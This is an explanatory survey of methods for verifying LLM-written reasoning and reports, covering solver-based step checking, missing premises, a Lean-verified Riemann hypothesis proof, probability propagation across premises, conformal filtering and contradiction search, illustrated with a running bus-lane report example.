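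The overall revision results fit that concern. When the model revised its failed chains using VeriCoT's feedback, pass rates rose by 8 to 15 percentage points, but the share of correct answers changed by less than 2 points on every test set and fell on ProofWriter. Some revisions may have repaired real faults that hadn't affected the answer, but others probably just made the reasoning easier to formalise.

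A translation can also be accurate but leave out part of the argument. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, trained a small model to write each step both in words and as a formula. The model received a full reward only when its answer was right and a prover accepted every formula. They warn that a full reward doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, because the formulas may not cover everything in the prose. They had first tried having the model write whole proofs in code, but few of the proofs ran, and those that did tended not to match the reasoning beside them.

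### Checking steps as the model writes them

VeriCoT waits for a finished chain, by which time one bad step may have spoiled the rest. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, run the solver during the writing instead. The model writes one step and sets out the premises it uses, any background knowledge it relies on, and its conclusion. A language model translates these, the solver looks for a counterexample, and LogicTrack gives the step a score:

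score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification

The weight λ sets how much each part counts. Fidelity is 1 if the premises come from the problem, the background knowledge is acceptable, and all of it can be true together, and 0 otherwise. Verification is 1 if the premises entail the conclusion and 0 if they contradict it or if the formulas are still malformed after several attempts. If the solver reaches no decision, the step gets a fraction of a point, since it may be correct but too hard for the solver. If the step's score or the running average is too low, the model receives the error log and rewrites the chain from that step onward.

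Hu and colleagues tested LogicTrack with seven models on eight sets of reasoning questions. They compared three measures for each pair of model and question set, and LogicTrack improved 133 of the 168 results. The pairs in the next table show how much its effect varied.

| Model and test | Right answers, before and after | Steps that failed the check, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, ProofWriter | 54.3% → 79.9% | 37.5% → 23.8% |
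| Gemini 2.5, FOLIO | 79.3% → 77.6% | 75.6% → 27.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, LogiQA | 61.9% → 54.6% | 46.3% → 16.1% |
| Gemini 2.5, SARA | 77.9% → 77.2% | 55.0% → 68.4% |

With LogicTrack, GPT-4o mini wrote far more steps that passed the check on LogiQA, but it reached fewer right answers. A fall in failed steps is weak evidence of better reasoning anyway, because LogicTrack rewrites steps until they pass much the same check that is later used to count failures.

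The share of correct answers is better evidence, and it doesn't clearly favour the solver. On SARA, GPT-4o mini rose from 60.3% to 73.2% when LogicTrack used only the verification score, and to 71.0% when it used only the fidelity score. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 52.9% to 62.5% with verification and to 64.0% with fidelity. Making a model state its premises and confirm where they came from helped about as much as testing whether the conclusion followed.

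Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned three smaller models on LogicTrack's records of failed and corrected steps. Without a solver, the fine-tuned Llama model answered 68.1% of questions correctly, compared with 56.8% for the original model using LogicTrack. But the fine-tuned model scored lower than the original on the measure that combines correct answers with verified steps (39.2% compared with 47.2%).

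### Choosing an unstated premise

VeriCoT asks for premises that are sufficient to entail a step, and such premises always exist. Any argument becomes valid with the addition of "if these premises are true, then so is the conclusion". A solver's approval therefore gives no sign that the missing premise was a reasonable one. The bus report could rest on any of these:

- A change causes whatever rise in trips follows it.
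- Something must have raised the number of trips, and nothing but the lane could have.
- Trips would not have risen this much without the lane.

Each of them completes the argument, given a suitable meaning of "caused". The first is absurd, and the fare cut counts against the second. The third is the most charitable reading, but it needs evidence, such as trip counts on similar routes that got the fare cut but no lane.

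An argument with an unstated premise or conclusion is called an enthymeme. In *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty*, Feng and Bikakis (2026) test a simple version of the task of completing one, in which a program chooses between two candidates for the missing part. An earlier method used a solver to check each candidate separately. On their five test sets, the solver gave both candidates the same verdict in 50% to 87% of the pairs, which left them tied.

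Part of the difficulty is that separate translations produce separate symbols. A solver has no idea that "dog bark" in a premise bears on "animal move" in a conclusion. Feng and Bikakis have a small language model guess which symbols entail or contradict each other, then score each candidate:

resistance = added conflict / maximum conflict − share of the conclusion already supported

The added conflict measures how much worse the formulas fit the guessed links when the solver must make the conclusion true. In the paper's simplest examples, a candidate that fully supports the conclusion scores −1 and one that contradicts it scores 1, so the method, PWAL, chooses the candidate with the lower score. Because the links are guesses, PWAL averages the score over 100 random selections of links.

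PWAL left at most 7% of pairs tied on any test set, but its choices weren't very good. On ARCT, a set of 444 arguments whose candidates are competing warrants, it chose correctly in 50.9% of cases and tied in 6.9%. On the pairs that a simpler version of the scoring had left tied, it scored between 49% and 57% across the test sets, counting a tie as half, where guessing would score 50%. The small language model did better than PWAL on all five sets when it judged the completed arguments directly, and it reached 70.1% on ARCT.

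PWAL records every formula and link, which would help someone find out why a choice went wrong, whereas the direct judgement comes with no reasoning to inspect. At this level of accuracy, though, there would be many wrong choices to examine. Both methods also start from two ready-made candidates, but a checker for reports has to generate its own, and all of them may be bad.

Even so, searching for the missing premise is probably the most useful way to apply a solver to prose, because it turns a gap in the argument into a claim that somebody can look up. The bus report never states that "trips would not have risen this much without the lane", so a claim-by-claim check would not have tested it.

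### A proof in which machines checked every step

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program checks every inference, so nobody had to translate it from prose or guess its premises.

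The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof the next day. Only two of their four criteria concern the inferences, requiring that the code compile and that proof-checking programs accept the result. They also confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis is correct and that the theorem at the end of the 17 million lines matches it exactly. To check the match, they copied the statement into a separate file and had two independent tools compare it with what Alpöge's code proves.

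The premises are just as easy to check. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, had a program list every assumption behind the main theorems and found only Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written program checked all 1,484,729 definitions and results the theorems depend on and found no errors. But Rubinstein had to explain in words why the formal theorems match what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, since no program can test that.

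It is easy to get a formal statement wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3: aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

The code compiles, but the statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made a theorem too easy to prove would be harder to notice, because the proof would pass every check despite proving the wrong statement.

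Sometimes the formal statement is correct but isn't the one a reader expects. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of those doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper. A reader who knew only that the code had passed could easily believe that a machine had checked the conjecture.

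Reading the statement can be a large job. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which another AI system proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The Riemann hypothesis was a much better case. Loeffler and Stoll had published a formal statement of it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) more than a year before the proof. Experts had vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and nobody had written it to suit Alpöge's argument.

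### Why most prose has no agreed formal statement

No such library exists for bus lanes. "The lane caused the rise in trips" could mean either of these:

- Without the lane, there would have been fewer than 4.4 million trips.
- Without the lane, there would still have been 4.0 million trips.

If the lane and the fare cut each brought in half of the extra passengers, there would have been 4.2 million trips without the lane, which makes the first statement true and the second false. A solver could accept the report's conclusion under one translation and reject it under the other, without making a mistake either time.

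When a statement has two possible meanings, mathematicians can look up the definition they have agreed on. For a report, somebody would have to ask the writer, who may never have decided between the two. If the writer is a language model, asking it afterwards may only produce a new claim. A checker can at least show which translation it used, because otherwise the reader can't tell which version of the argument the solver accepted.

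Even in mathematics, a formal proof and its explanation can differ. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page account of the proof for human readers, with help from AI systems. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements and doesn't fully prove any of them. The Lean code proves the hypothesis completely, but the machines checked only the code.

### Sound conclusions that mislead

Chan and colleagues argue that logical soundness is an unreliable test for fact-checking even when the premises are true and the translation into logic is perfect, because readers take more from a sentence than its literal content.

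Their main example begins with one verified fact, that tariffs for France will go up by 10%. A system then has to check the claim that tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up by 10%. In formal logic, "A" entails "A or B" whatever B is, so the claim passes. But people who hear "A or B" normally conclude that B is possible, so they will think that other European countries might face the increase, which the verified fact does not support.

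The same thing happens with weaker wording. If the increase for France is certain, then logically it is also possible, but a reader told only that it is "possible" will assume it might not happen. Similarly, "if interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up" is true whenever tariffs are going up regardless, but most readers will conclude that lower interest rates would prevent the increase.

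Chan and colleagues propose a remedy called claim expansion. A language model would list the further conclusions that readers are likely to draw from a claim, and the system would test each one with formal logic. The claim's score would depend on the share that passes. They reject the simpler idea of showing users the formal derivation, since many people wouldn't read it or would hand it to another language model. They also reject requiring claims to be sound and to meet a second test, because that would exclude many inferences that people rightly accept but that are unsound in formal logic, such as going from "the central bank may raise rates" to "it may not".

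The argument is convincing, but it includes no experiment, so it doesn't show how often sound claims mislead in practice. Chan and colleagues cite news reports and a central bank's press conference to show that claims with "or" are common. In those examples, though, the speakers seem not to have known which alternative was true, so "or" was the honest word. The case about possibility looks like a more realistic danger for reports, because a writer can say that an established finding "may" be true.

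A logically sound conclusion can still mislead, and every misleading conclusion in the paper's examples is literally true. A solver guarantees only that the conclusion is true if the premises are true and the formulas say what the text says. That guarantee is still useful because it rules out errors like the drug molecules that were too big for the pore. Claim expansion would rely on it too, because it still uses formal logic to test each conclusion that a reader might draw.

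The scoring is a weaker part of the proposal. If a model lists ten conclusions that readers might draw and nine pass, the claim scores 90%, even if the tenth is the one most readers will remember. The same fault let the bus report score 87.5%. A better rule might weight each conclusion by how many readers would draw it and how much it matters to them, but a solver can't supply either number.

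## How sure can one be of a conclusion that rests on many uncertain claims?

A logic solver can guarantee a conclusion only if every premise is true. In a report, each premise is at best very probable, and the small chances of error add up. If a conclusion follows from five premises that are each 95% likely, it is guaranteed only to be at least 75% likely, and with twenty such premises that minimum falls to zero.

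### How uncertainty adds up

The uncertainty of a claim is the probability that it is false, so a claim that is 95% likely has an uncertainty of 5%. The philosopher Ernest Adams built a system of logic around this rule for valid arguments:

uncertainty of the conclusion ≤ sum of the premises' uncertainties

If an argument is valid, its conclusion can be false only when at least one premise is false, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the premises' separate chances of being false. With five premises that are each 95% likely to be true, the sum is 25%, so the conclusion is at least 75% likely to be true. With twenty, the sum is 100%, so the rule no longer guarantees the conclusion any probability above zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with the first proof of this rule, in 1966.

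In the worst case, no two premises are ever false together. If there are 100 equally likely situations and each of twenty premises is false in five of them, then each situation has one false premise. Adams and Levine show in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that this worst case can occur whenever the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them.

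If the errors are independent, meaning that one premise being wrong makes the others no more or less likely to be wrong, the probabilities multiply:

0.95⁵ = 0.77
0.95²⁰ = 0.36

The table gives the probability that all the premises are true, depending on how their errors are related.

| Premises, each 95% likely | Errors never overlap | Errors are independent | Errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
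| 5 | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% | 95% |

The last column gives the probability of the weakest premise, which is only an upper limit on the probability that all the premises are true; the actual probability can be far lower. Scoring an argument by its weakest step, as some procedures with human judges do, can likewise overstate the chance that every step is right.

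Adams and Levine regard independence as an extra assumption that needs its own evidence. It often fails in reports. For example, claims from one careless newspaper tend to be wrong together, so the probability that they are all true is higher than multiplying their probabilities would give. Multiplying can also overestimate that probability. The bus project's three costs can't all be true, so their uncertainties must add up to at least 100%, and at least one cost can be no more than 67% likely. Giving each a probability of 95% would therefore be inconsistent.

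### When the inference is uncertain too

Adams's rule covers valid arguments, but most steps in a report fall short of entailment. Suppose that a conclusion is true in 90% of the cases in which all its premises are. The probability that the premises and the conclusion are all true is then:

probability that all the premises are true × 0.9

For five independent premises, each 95% likely to be true, the result falls from 77% to 70%, and the guaranteed minimum falls from 75% to 67.5%. For twenty such premises, the result falls from 36% to 32%.

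These figures measure how likely the argument is to succeed, but a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it fails. The museum may be closed for a holiday even if the speaker was wrong that today is Monday. In the example with twenty premises, if the conclusion is still true half the time when at least one premise is false, its probability is 36% plus half of 64%, or 68%. A low score for a long argument is therefore a reason to look for better support, but only weak evidence that the conclusion is false.

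### Conclusions that can survive a few errors

Adams and Levine describe a telephone survey in which 629 of 1,000 people say they are Democrats. The answers imply that exactly 629 of them are Democrats, but this conclusion depends on every answer being right. The answers also imply that at least 600 are Democrats, which still follows if any 29 of the Democrats' answers are discarded.

Suppose that each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. Adams's rule guarantees nothing about "exactly 629", because 1,000 times 1% is far more than 100%. For "at least 600", a refined version of the rule gives each premise a weight, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest group containing that premise whose removal would break the argument. Here the group has 30 members, so:

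uncertainty of the conclusion ≤ 629 × 1% / 30 = 21%

The conclusion is at least 79% likely however the errors are related, and practically certain if they are independent. Writers of reports can similarly choose claims that allow for some error. "Trips rose by at least 5%" would still be true despite small errors in the operator's counts that would make "trips rose by 10%" false.

### The lottery and the preface

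Claim-by-claim checkers usually discard these probabilities. They treat a claim as true once it passes, and anyone reasoning from the checked report will probably do the same. Two philosophical paradoxes show how this can go wrong.

Henry Kyburg presented the lottery paradox in 1959. A fair lottery has a million tickets and one prize, so ticket 1 has a 99.9999% chance of losing. If a probability that high, though short of certainty, is enough to accept a claim, it is reasonable to accept that ticket 1 will lose, and the same goes for every other ticket. But if people may combine the claims they accept, it is also reasonable to accept that every ticket will lose, which is certainly false. Because only one ticket can win, no two of these claims can be false together, so their one-in-a-million chances of being false add up to a 100% chance that one of them is false.

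In David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, a writer believes every statement in their book but admits in the preface that some errors must remain. All of these beliefs seem reasonable, yet they can't all be true. Readers of a long report are in the same position. If it has 200 independent claims that are each 99% likely to be true, the chance that it contains no errors is about 13%. A reader can sensibly accept any one claim while expecting at least one to be wrong.

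*Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012) reviews the main replies to these paradoxes. Kyburg proposed giving up or restricting the rule that lets people combine accepted claims, and called the habit of always insisting on it "conjunctivitis".

Another reply is to accept only what is certain, and so to suspend judgement about every ticket until the draw. Kyburg objected that this would leave people with almost no beliefs about the world. Makinson adds that suspending judgement has practical disadvantages. Someone who won't believe that a friend's tickets will lose has less reason to warn the friend against spending too much on them.

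Some computer scientists working on AI have preferred to treat an accepted claim as certain until something overturns it. A pass-or-fail checker does something similar. Makinson considers this approach too coarse because it leads back to the lottery paradox.

Makinson's own proposal is to keep combining claims but to count the loss each time:

uncertainty of "A and B" = uncertainty of A + uncertainty of B − probability that both are false

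The loss is small when the claims are very likely and the reasoner combines only a few of them. Makinson compares this to compressing an image, which does little harm if the image starts out sharp and isn't compressed too often. I find this reply the most useful for checking reports because it gives a reason to be stricter about each premise when an argument needs more of them. To guarantee that a conclusion is at least 95% likely, an argument with five premises needs each to be 99% likely, and one with twenty needs each to be 99.75% likely.

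Makinson also argues that it can be reasonable to keep conflicting beliefs if the conflict involves many of them and would be hard to remove. An author can recheck a book many times, but at some point further checking isn't worth the effort. This doesn't justify leaving the conflict in the bus report's costs, because it involves only three claims and one look at the project's accounts would probably settle it.

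New information can lower a conclusion's probability more than combining claims can. Makinson notes that however likely a conclusion is on the evidence so far, one more fact can reduce its probability to zero, unless it was already certain. Adams's rule doesn't limit this kind of loss. The fare cut in the bus report is a milder example.

### How ARES passes doubt from one claim to the next

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability), a method for carrying uncertainty through a chain of reasoning. The method assigns each base claim, meaning a fact given at the outset, a probability of being sound. It also uses an entailment model to score how well a set of premises supports a claim. In the experiments, this was usually a language model that chose one of seven labels, from "very likely"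 (1) to "very unlikely" (0).

One run of ARES works as follows:

1. Keep or drop each base claim at random, according to its probability.
2. Have the entailment model score the first derived claim against the claims kept so far.
3. Keep that derived claim with a probability equal to its score.
4. Do the same for each later claim, always scoring it against whatever the run has kept.

ARES repeats this many times and averages each claim's scores. It marks a claim as an error if its average falls below a threshold that You and colleagues chose using labelled examples.

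The faulty version of the bus calculation shows how ARES catches a propagated error. Step 2 puts the rise in trips at 500,000, but the counts show a rise of 400,000. Suppose the entailment model scores step 2 at 0.1 rather than 0, so that about 10 runs in every 100 keep it. In those 10 runs, the division that gives 20 dollars per added trip scores 1. In the other 90, nothing supports the figure of 500,000, so the division scores 0. Its average is therefore 0.1, the same low score as the step it depends on. Mukherjee and colleagues get a similar result by tracing errors through a dependency graph, which ARES doesn't need.

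Trying every combination of kept and dropped claims would take too long, because each extra claim doubles the number of combinations. You and colleagues prove that a limited number of random runs is enough:

N ≥ ln(2m / δ) / (2ε²)

Here N is the number of runs and m is the number of derived claims. The largest acceptable error in an average is ε, and δ is the acceptable chance that any of the averages is off by more than that. For ten steps, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence:

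ln(2 × 10 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.1²) = 5.99 / 0.02 ≈ 300 runs

You et al. settled for 90% confidence, which takes 265 runs. Longer chains need few extra runs, and 415 are enough for 100 steps at 95% confidence. Halving the error to 0.05 takes many more, about 1,200 for ten steps. In practice, many runs repeat the same queries to the entailment model, so ARES can reuse the results, and it needed only 3% to 31% of the theoretical number of samples.

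### Where ARES beat a plain judge

With GPT-4o mini as the entailment model, the average F1 was 72.1% over four benchmarks, 8.2 percentage points higher than competing methods, and 90.3% on long artificial chains, 27.6 points higher. F1 here is the average of the scores for sound and unsound steps. The next table adds results for a smaller model, Qwen3 4B. The plain judge read the whole chain and scored all its steps together, while the method in the last column scored each step against everything before it.

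| Benchmark and model | ARES | Plain judge | Everything before the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench, GPT-4o mini | 64.0% | 64.3% | 59.6% |
| PRMBench, Qwen3 4B | 63.6% | 67.5% | 64.1% |
| DeltaBench, GPT-4o mini | 70.8% | 38.1% | 69.9% |
| DeltaBench, Qwen3 4B | 49.8% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| ClaimTrees, GPT-4o mini | 90.3% | 62.8% | 49.1% |
| ClaimTrees, Qwen3 4B | 72.3% | 50.2% | 48.0% |
| CaptainCookRecipes, GPT-4o mini | 63.3% | 53.0% | 42.8% |
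| CaptainCookRecipes, Qwen3 4B | 51.7% | 36.6% | 38.4% |

On PRMBench, the plain judge matched ARES when both used GPT-4o mini and beat it when both used Qwen. A reward model trained to score steps in mathematics also did slightly better on PRMBench on its own (74.9%) than as the entailment model inside ARES (73.6%). On DeltaBench, ARES did far better than the plain judge with GPT-4o mini, but barely better than the simpler method in the last column.

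ARES's clear gains are on ClaimTrees and CaptainCookRecipes, which You and colleagues built to contain propagated errors. They removed a logical rule or a recipe ingredient, which made every later step that depended on it unsound. They note that errors spread less in the natural benchmarks. ARES therefore seems most useful for long chains in which each step depends heavily on earlier ones, and reports vary a lot in how well they fit that description.

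ARES's mathematical guarantee is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It guarantees only that the average from 300 runs is probably close to the average from infinitely many runs with the same entailment model. If that model always gives a bad inference a score of 1, ARES will also report 1, and the guarantee will still hold. You et al. acknowledge that a poorly calibrated entailment model makes the scores unreliable. ARES also takes the probabilities of the base claims as given.

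Dropping claims at random causes a further problem for arguments like the one about the bus lane. In their main experiments, You and colleagues kept each base claim with a probability of 95%. If a run dropped the fare cut, the entailment model would receive a stronger case for the lane than the one in the full report. Keeping every base claim avoids this and usually gave better results on ClaimTrees when the entailment model could give intermediate scores.

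### Deleting doubtful claims without stranding others

A checker can also delete the claims it doubts and vouch for the rest. An earlier method by Mohri and Hashimoto gives each claim a risk score and deletes every claim above a cut-off. It chooses the cut-off by conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labelled examples to find one with a known error rate. But the method treats the claims as independent, so it can delete a claim that a later one depends on.

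Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, give an example from a problem about points on a line. The solution derives two expressions for the slope and then sets "these" equal. The earlier method deleted the second expression but kept the step that uses it, so readers couldn't tell what "these" referred to. Deleting the project's total cost from the bus report would similarly leave the figure of 25 dollars per added trip with no visible basis.

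Their stricter standard, coherent factuality, requires each remaining claim to be deducible from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. To apply this standard, the method first has GPT-4o build a graph of which claims in the text depend on which others. GPT-4 also gives five other answers to the same question, and a claim gets a higher risk score the less often it reappears in them. In the version that worked best at strict settings, half of a claim's score depends on the scores of the claims that rest on it.

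For a given cut-off, the method deletes the claims above it and every claim that depends on a deleted one, directly or indirectly. This can remove some true claims, but as long as the graph is right, it never keeps a claim without the claims it depends on. To choose the cut-off, the method applies this procedure to labelled answers and finds how high the cut-off can go in each before an error remains. It then picks a value at which slightly more than the desired share of those answers would be free of errors.

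If the target is 90%, the guarantee is:

90% ≤ probability that the filtered answer is coherently factual

At the 90% setting, about nine in ten filtered answers should contain no faulty claim, which is much stronger than nine in ten claims being true. On problems from MATH, Rubin-Toles and colleagues report reaching 90% while keeping 80% or more of the claims, although the figure in their results section is "close to 80%". At the 85% setting, they kept nearly 90% of the claims. Of the error-free answers at the 90% setting, 64% still contained the right final answer, the same as with the earlier method.

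### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if the labelled answers and the new one are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source and their order doesn't matter. A cut-off chosen on competition maths therefore has no guarantee for reports about bus lanes. Even within one subject, the 90% is an average, so the rate could be lower on hard questions and higher on easy ones.

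Rubin-Toles and colleagues also point out that what counts as deducible depends on the annotator, since a step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be to a schoolchild. If annotators judge the filtered answers directly, the 90% minimum holds even with a bad graph. But the experiments were calibrated with labels that take less work to collect, and these assume that the graph is right. Performance strayed from the target on FELM, a set of word problems, and the researchers suggest that this could be due to wrong graphs or to these labels.

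Graphs may be harder to produce for reports. GPT-4o struggled with long answers containing many claims, and its graphs for biographies were nonsensical and contained cycles.

I think the biggest difficulty for ordinary arguments is the assumption, which Rubin-Toles and colleagues describe as benign, that a claim deducible from some information stays deducible when more good information arrives. This is true of proofs but not of the bus report's causal argument, where the filter could even delete the claim about the fare cut as doubtful and keep the conclusion which that claim weakens.

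### How much of the answer is left

An empty answer contains no errors, so a filter can always meet its target by deleting everything. The share of claims it keeps therefore matters as much as the guarantee. In *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) found that the 2025 method removed up to 60% of the true claims at targets above 90%. They replaced its hand-made risk scores with a model trained to keep as many true claims as possible, and kept up to 141% more true claims on MATH. The final filtering still uses the original procedure, so the guarantee is the same.

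The losses can be greater outside mathematics. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, found that the 2025 method kept on average only 17% of the claims on a question-answering dataset, and often none. Their alternative applies the cut-off while the model is still writing and stops when the risk gets too high. They also offer the reverse guarantee, that the output probably includes every true claim, though this lets in some false ones.

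*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, July 2026) extended coherent factuality to scientific text. The system checks each statement as the model writes it, using rules for physical laws, a neural model and a comparison with any equations or images. If a statement fails, the model tries another continuation from the statements that have already passed. On PhyX, a set of physics problems, 91.7% of the output was scientifically valid, compared with 76.8% for GPT-4 alone. With a 90% target, the system kept 80% of the claims, while a filter that treated claims as independent kept 65%.

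I give these results little weight as evidence that dependency graphs help. A version of the system without the graph did better on PhyX, with 92.1% validity and 53.1% correct answers, compared with 91.7% and 50.1% for the full system. The paper also gives GPT-4's accuracy on PhyX as 43.5% in one place and 45.8% in another.

### Calculating a claim's probability from the evidence

ARES takes the probabilities of its base claims as given, and FactReasoner is one way to estimate them. Marinescu and colleagues give every claim an initial 50% probability of being true and every retrieved passage a high one, such as 99%. A language model then judges whether each passage entails or contradicts each claim, and how strongly. It can also compare the passages with each other. FactReasoner combines these judgements into one probability model and calculates how likely each claim is to be true.

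In their example, one passage entails a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. Under their formulas, the supporting passage multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 3.9, and the opposing one multiplies them by 0.12. The odds start at 1, so:

1 × 3.9 × 0.12 = 0.47

Odds of 0.47 to 1 are a probability of 32%, so the claim is probably false. If a third passage then contradicts the passage that opposes the claim, the claim's probability rises to 59%, although the third passage contains nothing about the claim itself. A checker that compared the claim with one passage at a time would miss this effect.

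The calculation can count the same evidence twice. If two newspapers reworded the press office's statement about the bus lane, each might seem to support the causal claim with probability 0.8. If the model didn't link the two passages, the claim's probability would rise from about 80% with one newspaper to 94% with both, even though the second added no new evidence. FactReasoner can remove duplicate passages, but reworded copies are harder to recognise.

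FactReasoner links claims to passages and passages to each other, but it doesn't link the claims in the text directly to each other. It therefore can't test whether the 25 dollars per added trip follows from the cost and the trip counts. If no single passage entails or contradicts that figure, its probability stays at 50%. The final score also counts every claim above 50% as supported, regardless of how far above. A report with twenty claims at 51% would score 100%, even though the chance that all of them were true would be about one in 700,000 if the claims were independent.

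## How are contradictions found across a long text?

A contradiction search looks for claims in a text that cannot all be true. Comparing claims two at a time is slow in a long report, and it misses conflicts that involve three or more claims. Newer methods have a judge model check a group of claims together, then narrow the group down to the few that conflict. On real texts, judge models still miss many contradictions and report many that aren't there.

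### Why comparing every pair is not enough

The number of pairs to compare grows roughly with the square of the number of claims. A text with 30 claims contains 435 pairs, and one with 500 contains 124,750. Even a careful judge therefore raises many false alarms in a long text. If it wrongly flags 1% of consistent pairs, it raises about 1,250 false alarms in a report with 500 claims and no contradictions.

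With a perfect judge, a pairwise checker would raise no false alarms but would still miss some conflicts. The bus report gives a total cost of 10 million dollars, with 6 million for the lane and 5 million for the signals. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three can't. If the total were 11 million, every pair would still be consistent, and all three claims could be true together. The checker gets the same three answers in both cases, so no rule for combining those answers can separate the impossible costs from the possible ones.

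The proof in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* extends this to larger sets. For example, a company might have N depots, each of which opened in one of N − 1 years. For every pair of depots, there is a claim that the two opened in different years. Any two of these claims can be true together, because two years are enough to satisfy both. But all the claims can be true together only if the depots opened in N different years, and there are only N − 1.

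With four depots and three years, there are six claims, one for each pair of depots. Removing any one claim makes the other five consistent, because the two depots it named can then share a year. A checker would therefore miss this conflict even if it examined every group of five claims.

In the worst case, whether a set of claims is consistent depends on every one of them. Suppose 20 towns lie in a circle and hold a two-party election, and for each pair of neighbouring towns there is a claim that they voted for the same party or for different ones. The claims are consistent exactly when an even number of them are "different", so changing any one claim changes the answer. Few reports contain such a case, but it means that no shortcut works for every text.

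### Narrowing eight claims down to three

The same paper presents QXR (Query-eXplain-and-Repair), which uses a judge model only to check whether the claims in a group can all be true together. If the full set fails this check, QXR narrows it to a minimal conflicting set with QuickXplain, an algorithm from 2004. QuickXplain splits the claims in two and searches one half while still giving the judge the other half as context.

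The bus report's eight claims can show how this works, in a new order:

1. The project cost 25 dollars per added yearly trip.
2. The project cost 10 million dollars in all.
3. Yearly trips were 4.0 million before the lane opened.
4. Yearly trips were 4.4 million after the lane opened.
5. The city cut fares in the month the lane opened.
6. Building the lane took 6 million dollars of the project's cost.
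7. The lane caused the rise in trips.
8. Signals, a separate item in the project, took 5 million dollars.

Claims 1 to 4 are consistent, and so are claims 5 to 8. A checker that examined the two halves separately would pass the whole report, because the conflict between claims 2, 6 and 8 lies partly in each half. QuickXplain finds it with these questions:

| Claims shown to the judge | Answer | What QuickXplain concludes |
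|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Inconsistent | There is a conflict to find |
| 5 to 8 | Consistent | The conflict needs something from 1 to 4 |
| 3 to 8 | Consistent | It needs claim 1 or claim 2 |
| 2 to 8 | Inconsistent | Drop claim 1 and keep claim 2 |
| 2 and 5 to 8 | Inconsistent | Drop claims 3 and 4 |
| 2, 7 and 8 | Consistent | The conflict also needs claim 5 or claim 6 |
| 2, 6, 7 and 8 | Inconsistent | Drop claim 5 and keep claim 6 |
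| 2 and 6 | Consistent | The conflict also needs claim 7 or claim 8 |
| 2, 6 and 8 | Inconsistent | Drop claim 7 and keep claim 8 |

That takes nine questions if the judge makes no mistakes and the program reuses earlier answers. None of the 28 pairwise comparisons would have found a contradiction.

The saving is much larger in long texts. To find a conflict of k claims among N, QuickXplain needs a number of questions that grows in proportion to:

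k × log N

Finding a single three-claim conflict among 500 claims this way should take a few dozen questions. Any method that relies on yes-or-no answers about groups of claims needs at least 25 questions in the worst case, because there are 20.7 million possible groups of three.

QXR then removes as few claims as it can to break the conflicts it has found, and checks the remaining claims again. In the example, it has to remove claim 2, 6 or 8. Removing the lane's cost or the signals' cost leaves seven consistent claims, but removing the total doesn't, because 25 dollars for each of 400,000 added trips still comes to 10 million. In the next round, QXR would find a conflict between claims 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8 and have to remove a second claim. An unlucky first choice can therefore lead QXR to remove a claim that it could have kept.

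QXR also starts its search only if the judge detects that the full set is inconsistent, so the search won't start if the judge misses a conflict among 500 claims.

### How much valid text QXR kept

The experiments compared QXR with a single request in which the same model read all the claims and returned the largest group that could be true together. Two of the three test sets came from VitaminC and FEVER, collections of claims for testing fact-checkers. The VitaminC sets had 24 to 32 claims with 2 to 6 planted contradictions, and the FEVER sets had 20 to 62 claims and pieces of evidence. The third, RAMDocs, consisted of search results with conflicting answers, cut into 30 snippets.

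The table shows what share of the valid claims each method kept, and what share of the claims it kept were valid.

| Test set and judge | Valid claims kept: single request | Valid claims kept: QXR | Kept claims that were valid: single request | Kept claims that were valid: QXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC, Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.4% | 96.8% | 65.4% | 98.5% |
| VitaminC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.7% | 95.7% | 99.7% | 97.5% |
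| VitaminC, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.6% | 99.5% | 98.4% | 95.6% |
| FEVER, Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 95.8% | 99.5% | 97.1% |
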